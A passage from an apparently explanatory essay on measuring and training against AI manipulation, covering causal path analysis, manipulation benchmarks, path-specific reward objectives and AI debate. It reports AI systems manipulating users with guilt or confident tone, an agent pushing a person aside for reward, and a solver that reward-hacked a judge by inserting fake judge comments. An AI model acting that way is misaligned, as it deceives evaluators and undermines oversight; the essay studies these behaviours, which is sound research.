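The negative correlations between belief change and appeals to guilt or fear don't solve this problem, because the model may have appealed to guilt when the participant was already resisting. That resistance, which earlier messages could have affected, would then be a common cause of the appeal and the belief change. To measure the effect of appealing to guilt, researchers would have to randomize whether the model does so at a given point in the conversation.

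The 8.8% figure is more relevant to selection conditions, because the model used these cues without being told to. But to attribute the cues to its goal, we would need to know how often the model uses them without a goal. The study lacks that comparison because its control group read cards.

The *CogManip* benchmark uses GPT-4o to simulate a user with a written personality and a dilemma, such as a purchase or a career decision. The simulated user talks to each of 13 models for four turns in each of 1,000 scenarios. Another copy of GPT-4o scores the dialogues from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulative strategies, based on the model's replies and written reasoning. Four models averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. Fourteen human annotators also scored a sample of 1,680 dialogues.

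The benchmark includes an index of how well the simulated user resisted. Across 65 averages, one for each model in each of five kinds of scenario, this index correlated at −0.89 with the manipulation score. This doesn't show how the tactics would affect real people. If the same judge supplied both scores, the correlation may also partly reflect a bias toward scoring resistance lower in more manipulative conversations.

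CogManip is more informative about selection. Each assistant receives an instruction about its main objective that the simulated user can't see. Changing this instruction considerably changed DeepSeek-V3.2's tactics, whether the new instruction was benign or harmful. A selection condition concerns this kind of dependence, although a new instruction can change more than the model's goal.

A simulated user would also let researchers avoid the recanting witness problem, though CogManip doesn't attempt this. Researchers can copy a language model and give each copy a different message, with the same starting point and random numbers. They could then see which users each message interests, which is the information missing from models A and B. The results would apply to GPT-4o, however, and we would need separate evidence that people respond the same way.

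### Varying evidence and tone independently

A more direct way to test a path condition is to split the message into the parts that act on different paths and randomise each part. For the physics answer, each evaluator would receive one of four messages: the bare answer, the answer with evidence in a neutral tone, the answer in a confident tone without evidence, or the answer with evidence in a confident tone. The bypass effect is the difference in acceptance between the confident answer without evidence and the bare answer. With this test, we don't have to imagine an evaluator who deliberates as if she had received one message while feeling as if she had received another.

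*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops this idea into a general theory that replaces questions about nested counterfactuals with questions that future randomised trials could answer. The theory doesn't require anyone to intervene on the mediator, which is useful because rewriting a message is much easier than setting how much authority somebody feels.

The experiment would also show whether evidence and tone interact. With the acceptance rates in the running example, about 80 evaluators per message would give an 80% chance of detecting the 0.2 bypass effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the interaction, which is also 0.2, would take about 145 per message because it depends on all four rates. Smaller effects would require many more evaluators, roughly 1,100 for each of the two messages compared if the bypass effect were 0.05.

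Randomising the parts doesn't guarantee that they act on separate paths. To measure each path separately, the evidence must affect verdicts only through understanding, and the tone only through felt authority. But a derivation full of equations may look authoritative to someone who can't follow it, and a confident tone may make people read the derivation more carefully. Researchers could give participants a short quiz on the evidence and ask how authoritative the message sounded. If the confident tone improved quiz scores, it would be acting partly through understanding, and its effect when the evidence is present would no longer measure felt authority alone. Equal scores would be some evidence that the tone doesn't act through understanding, but they wouldn't prove that the paths are separate, because a quiz can miss differences in understanding.

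The same method could test the explanations for why making many claims persuades people. Some evaluators would receive three relevant facts, others the same three plus nine true but irrelevant ones, and others twelve relevant facts. If adding irrelevant facts increased persuasion nearly as much as adding relevant ones, people would seem to be responding to the length of the list. Researchers could also assign the AI a right or a wrong answer to defend, as Jones and colleagues did, and measure the gap between the two for each kind of message. The experiment would then test both a path condition and a response condition.

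Such experiments are easiest with fixed messages, which may underestimate how persuasive an AI can be in conversation. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. One compromise is to let an AI converse freely while a second system rewrites each reply in a neutral or confident tone, chosen at random for each participant. Fact-checkers would have to confirm that the rewriting left the claims unchanged. The tone could also influence how the participant responded, and the first AI would have to adapt to that response, so after the first reply the tone could affect which evidence the participant saw.

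## Training an AI to gain nothing from certain paths

An AI rewarded whenever an evaluator accepts its answer can gain from every path to acceptance, including manipulation. A developer who can't catch each manipulative message could change the reward instead. Farquhar and colleagues propose calculating the reward as if the AI's actions had no effect on certain parts of the world, such as a person's preferences. The AI can still change those parts, but it gains no reward from changing them.

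### Delicate states

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *delicate* if it is both subtle (we can't easily specify a reward for it) and manipulable (deliberate influence on it can easily do harm). Political beliefs are an example. Building a system that ranks them from best to worst may be unethical, and someone who sets out to change them can do a lot of damage.

A state can be subtle for other reasons too. We may think some outcomes are better than others but not trust the designers to describe which. A goal may be clear but illegal, such as pushing a share price to a certain level. Or the designers may want to keep roles separate, as we do when we ask judges to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

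The usual way to fix an AI that behaves badly is to improve its reward. For a recommender that influences politics, that would mean deciding which political beliefs it should encourage. Removing the recommender's incentive to change users' beliefs avoids this decision, although someone still has to decide which states are delicate.

### Calculating the reward

The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw a causal model and mark the delicate state, Z.
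2. Choose a default action, a₀, and assume some policy for the AI's later actions.
3. Work out Z(a₀), the value the delicate state would have had after the default action.
4. Score each possible action a by the reward it would earn if Z had that value and everything else responded to a.

Ordinary training maximises E[R(a, Z(a))], where R is the AI's reward. The path-specific objective is

E[R(a, Z(a₀))]

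Subtracting the expected reward of the default action turns this into one of Pearl's path-specific effects. The subtracted amount is the same for every action a, so it doesn't change which action is best.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an AI trained on this objective has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state. Z(a₀) doesn't depend on the AI's action a, so the model that determines the AI's score has no causal path from a through Z to the reward.

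In the physics example, suppose felt authority is delicate and the default is the bare answer in a neutral tone. The AI's score is then the probability of acceptance with C held at 0.

| Message | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Confident tone, no evidence | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Evidence, neutral tone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Evidence, confident tone | 0.9 | 0.5 |

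The training still rewards the AI for offering evidence but no longer rewards it for sounding confident. It doesn't reward the AI for avoiding a confident tone either, because the last two messages earn the same reward. If the AI picked up a confident tone from its initial training text, this training might leave the tone in place, and evaluators would keep accepting 90% of its answers. A developer who wants to remove the tone has to break the tie, for example with a small penalty for it.

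Step 3 requires an estimate of something that didn't happen. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate how the delicate state would develop under a trusted policy. If that is too difficult, designers can use a rule for how the state normally changes, or hold it at its present value. In every case, the estimate must not depend on the action the AI is about to take, because that dependence would bring the incentive back.

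### The ice cream and the river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an AI trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route would earn 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking it. The AI can push the person into the water, which earns no reward itself but clears the route.

An ordinary AI barges and then takes the short way, earning 10. For a path-specific AI, the designers mark the person's position as delicate and hold it at "on the path". The AI then gains nothing from the short way, however hard it has barged, so it goes the long way and earns 1. This lower reward isn't a failure, because the designers cared about more than the reward measured. If they had known to subtract 11 for barging, the ordinary AI would have scored −1 and the path-specific AI 1.

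The listed payoffs also produce a tie under the path-specific objective, because barging and then going the long way would score 1 too. Ruling that out takes something like a small penalty for delay.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried an AI that acts at random 10% of the time and so occasionally barges by accident. Once the person is in the river, the AI's next calculation starts from there, so it takes the short way. It scored 1.43 on average, or 0.9 after the penalty for barging. An AI that refused the short way even after an accident would have scored even lower.

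Adapting to accidents seems sensible when the path is already clear, but it is less reassuring when the AI is dealing with a judge. An AI trained this way wouldn't try to make a judge trust it blindly, but it could still exploit a judge who already did, perhaps with an argument that works only on someone who isn't checking.

### Influence that nobody is trying to have

Farquhar and colleagues' second experiment uses a simulated recommender designed by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article, and the recommender earns a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal and return more often. They also become more interested in the topics the recommender shows them. Farquhar and colleagues treated these interests, but not loyalty, as delicate because, in their view, a service may fairly win loyalty by being good.

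Many recommenders learned in parallel, and every ten steps copies of the best replaced the worst. This competition rewards ordinary recommenders for making their users more predictable. When the researchers calculated the scores as if users' interests had stayed at a baseline, users' actual interests drifted more slowly, and the recommendations were about as accurate as before. The three ways of estimating the baseline worked similarly well, and none added more than 15% to the training time.

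But the drift didn't stop. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some, because these users grow fonder of anything they see. An accurate recommender causes more because it shows people the same topics again and again, and it would do so even if it gained nothing from the drift.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily under pressure in the right places but not when someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves while others pull them in many directions. The large persuasion experiments don't test this, since they used AIs to change people's minds on purpose. Stability is also much easier to disprove than to prove. If the articles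 that a user finds most interesting would also radicalise them, a recommender trained only to maximise clicks will radicalise them anyway.

One could instead penalise the AI for any change in the delicate state. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, a thesis by one of the three researchers behind the method, Carey (2024) points out that this gives the AI a reason to control people's preferences, because it loses reward when they move away from a baseline. That may be what we want if other people are deliberately spreading extremism and the recommender is supposed to resist them, but it would be strange to want it for someone discovering a new interest. Under a path-specific objective, by contrast, the AI acts as if it couldn't influence people's preferences, and people remain free to change.

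### A debater and its judge

In a debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a user judges who won. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) drew this as a causal diagram in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*. In the diagram, a question leads to a series of statements by each system, the statements affect the user's judgement, and each system's reward depends on that judgement. Another of their diagrams describes a "counterfactual oracle", which is rewarded for how accurate its prediction would have been if nobody had read it. Such an oracle can't gain by predicting that a company will fail and causing the failure by scaring off investors.

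A debater can't earn its reward in quite the same way, because if nobody had read its argument, the argument couldn't have changed the verdict, and every argument would score the same. The diagram of debate represents the judge with a single node, and a debater's argument can affect its reward only through that node, so marking it as delicate would leave the AI with nothing to learn.

The judge's beliefs do seem to fit the definition of a delicate state, though. People want to use debate for questions they can't check themselves, so they can't say in advance what the judge ought to believe, and a skilled debater could mislead the judge on purpose. But debate is also meant to change those beliefs. Similarly, the AI tutor that Carroll and colleagues discuss would be useless if it had no incentive to change what its students believe about mathematics.

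Holding all of the judge's beliefs at a baseline could even make things worse. Suppose the verdict depends on what the judge believes about the answer and on how unpleasant it would be to reject it. If the beliefs are fixed, the AI has no incentive to argue and can gain only by applying pressure that makes rejection more unpleasant.

So we have to treat parts of the judge's state separately. In the physics example, the path through understanding of the evidence (E) has to remain open, while felt authority (C) is a reasonable choice for a delicate state. Other reasonable choices are the judge's affection for the debater, fear of looking stupid and confidence in their own competence. The list should also include the penalty for rejecting an answer, and perhaps beliefs unrelated to the question, such as the judge's politics.

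Even felt authority is not an easy choice, because a confident tone can be informative. Holding C at its baseline removes the AI's gain from bluffing, but also its gain from matching its tone to how likely it is to be right. A developer who wanted honest confidence would have to reward it separately, for instance by asking for a probability and scoring it against the correct answer where one is known.

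### What the AI could still gain by

If the delicate state covers whatever in the judge lies outside reason, the method enforces part of the bypassing account. It removes the AI's reason for choosing a confident tone, so it works as a selection condition about a path. It doesn't enforce the path condition itself, because the AI may still use that tone out of habit and change verdicts by doing so. Carey shows that an AI optimising such an objective can't intend to influence the delicate state, in Ward and colleagues' sense of intention.

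The method has no effect on the crafted report, in which an AI runs eight checks and mentions only one that passed. That report influences the judge only through the judge's understanding of the evidence, so the AI gets the same reward for it as before. An AI trained this way can still be careless, in Klenk's sense, about whether its messages reveal reasons. It can also still do harm, since a judge may accept a wrong answer because of misleading evidence presented in a neutral tone.

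We could adapt the method to the covertness account by treating the judge's awareness as the delicate state and full disclosure as the default. The AI would then earn reward as if the judge knew about its tactics. In the invented cases used to test that account, this would remove most of the reward for imitating the judge's writing style, but also most of the reward for the honest report. The AI would earn the most reward by making the judge feel guilty, so the objective would have the same weaknesses as the covertness account.

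### What an opponent's rebuttal adds

An opponent can counter selective evidence. If the opponent can see all eight checks, it has every reason to report the ones that failed, and a judge who knows there were eight can work out the rest. In the earlier example, evaluators who saw all eight results rejected nearly all wrong answers and still accepted nearly all right ones. With such an opponent, an AI defending a wrong answer gains very little by hiding the failures. The rebuttal makes the verdict track the truth, which is a response condition, and nobody has to decide which parts of the judge are delicate.

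It is less clear that a rebuttal counters tone. The opponent can point out that the other side is bluffing, but it also earns reward by winning, so it may bluff too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge written debates between AIs about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a bias, using jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, or people's tendency to favour whatever comes first. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), and it could help the wrong side as well as the right one.

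Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, which held the rebuttal at the value it had under the baseline message. Their figure is therefore close to a path-specific effect that excludes the path through the opponent's reply. A live opponent might have exposed a fallacy and reduced the effect. The rewriting also changed more than style, because the longer versions contained an additional reason. The researchers kept only versions that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so rhetoric in general may have a smaller effect than the one they measured.

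Afterwards, 88 participants correctly identified the side with the biased rhetoric. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This fits the idea that recognising a tactic weakens it, but people may also be more likely to see bias in a side they have just voted against.

Debate can still be better than a single adviser. In Carro, Mester and colleagues' (2026) *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology before and after reading an argument. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With one AI arguing for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Part of the gain from debate may come from its low starting point, since people who became unsure and guessed would have reached 50%. The final figures, perhaps the fairer comparison, differ by about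 nine percentage points.

The effect of a persuader's skill also depends on whether the persuader has an opponent. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive. We would expect this if an opponent uses some of that skill to find mistakes.

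### Debate as a training method

These studies used debaters that had not been trained on those judges' verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. One player proposed a solution to a mathematics problem, and in the debate version a critic then argued that the solution was wrong. The judge had no answer key, but the researchers did, so they could tell when the judge was fooled.

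Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. It learned to use authoritative language and to write comments that appeared to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. With a critic, the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the solver's accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and stayed there. The authoritative language is a clear case of an AI learning to use the path through felt authority because doing so increased its reward, even though this judge was a machine.

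However, the critic exploited the judge too. In early experiments it won almost every time by writing at great length, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also prevents the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. The limit blocked that path but not others. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations and wrote in capitals. Letting the solver reply made this judge more accurate, although the solver's replies were also full of capitals and accusations.

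Some critics were told to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but training for the judge's verdict produced the same nitpicking with or without that instruction. This is a good argument for changing what the AI gains as well as what we ask of it.

Extra rounds of argument don't always help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges on programming and logic problems without training any of the models. A critic helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to take the critic's opinion as testimony instead of checking it. When a judge takes a rebuttal on trust,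 the rebuttal also works through felt authority.

We could combine the two approaches by scoring both debaters as if the judge's sense of authority were at its baseline. A rough way to do this would be to have another system rewrite every statement in the same neutral style before the judge reads it, so that the debaters could win only by what they said. But if a page of equations impressed the judge in any style, the debaters would learn to write pages of equations, because training rewards them for influencing the judge through any path the designers left open, including those labelled "evidence" by mistake.

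### Obstacles in practice

Carey observes that by 2024 only a handful of practical experiments had used causal ideas about incentives. To apply a path-specific objective, a developer needs either the AI's own causal model of how it influences people or good data on how people would change without the AI's influence. Most leading systems don't contain an explicit causal model, and the data can be expensive. For debates with several turns, experiments alone usually can't identify the path-specific effects, so the developer also has to rely on a simulation or further assumptions. The resulting AI may also perform worse, as did the one that took a longer route to its ice cream.

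A diagram that shows no harmful incentive does not guarantee a harmless AI, because the incentives it shows depend on which part of the system we model as the agent. Carey considers a common type of learning system that estimates the long-term reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we model the whole system as the agent, it can have an incentive to change its future surroundings. If we model only the part that picks the highest estimate, those changes become side effects and the incentive disappears, even though the system behaves the same way.

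Carroll and colleagues distinguish removing an incentive, for example by making an AI unable to affect people, from hiding it by training the AI with a deliberately inaccurate causal model. A path-specific objective hides the incentive, because the judge's impression of the AI's authority still affects verdicts. If the developer later trains the same AI on ordinary approval, sounding authoritative will be rewarded again. They also argue that the method hides value judgements in technical choices, because someone has to specify which parts of a person an AI may influence and what would have happened naturally. Farquhar and colleagues agree that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical question.

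*MONA* (2025) applies the same graphical test to a method that is easier to use, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, the AI tries to maximise only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, ignoring later rewards. It has an incentive to control only the current state and the reward and approval that come with it, whereas an ordinary AI has an incentive to control every later state and reward. A debater trained this way would gain nothing by flattering the judge in its first speech to win with its third, but it could still gain by flattering whoever approves the first speech.
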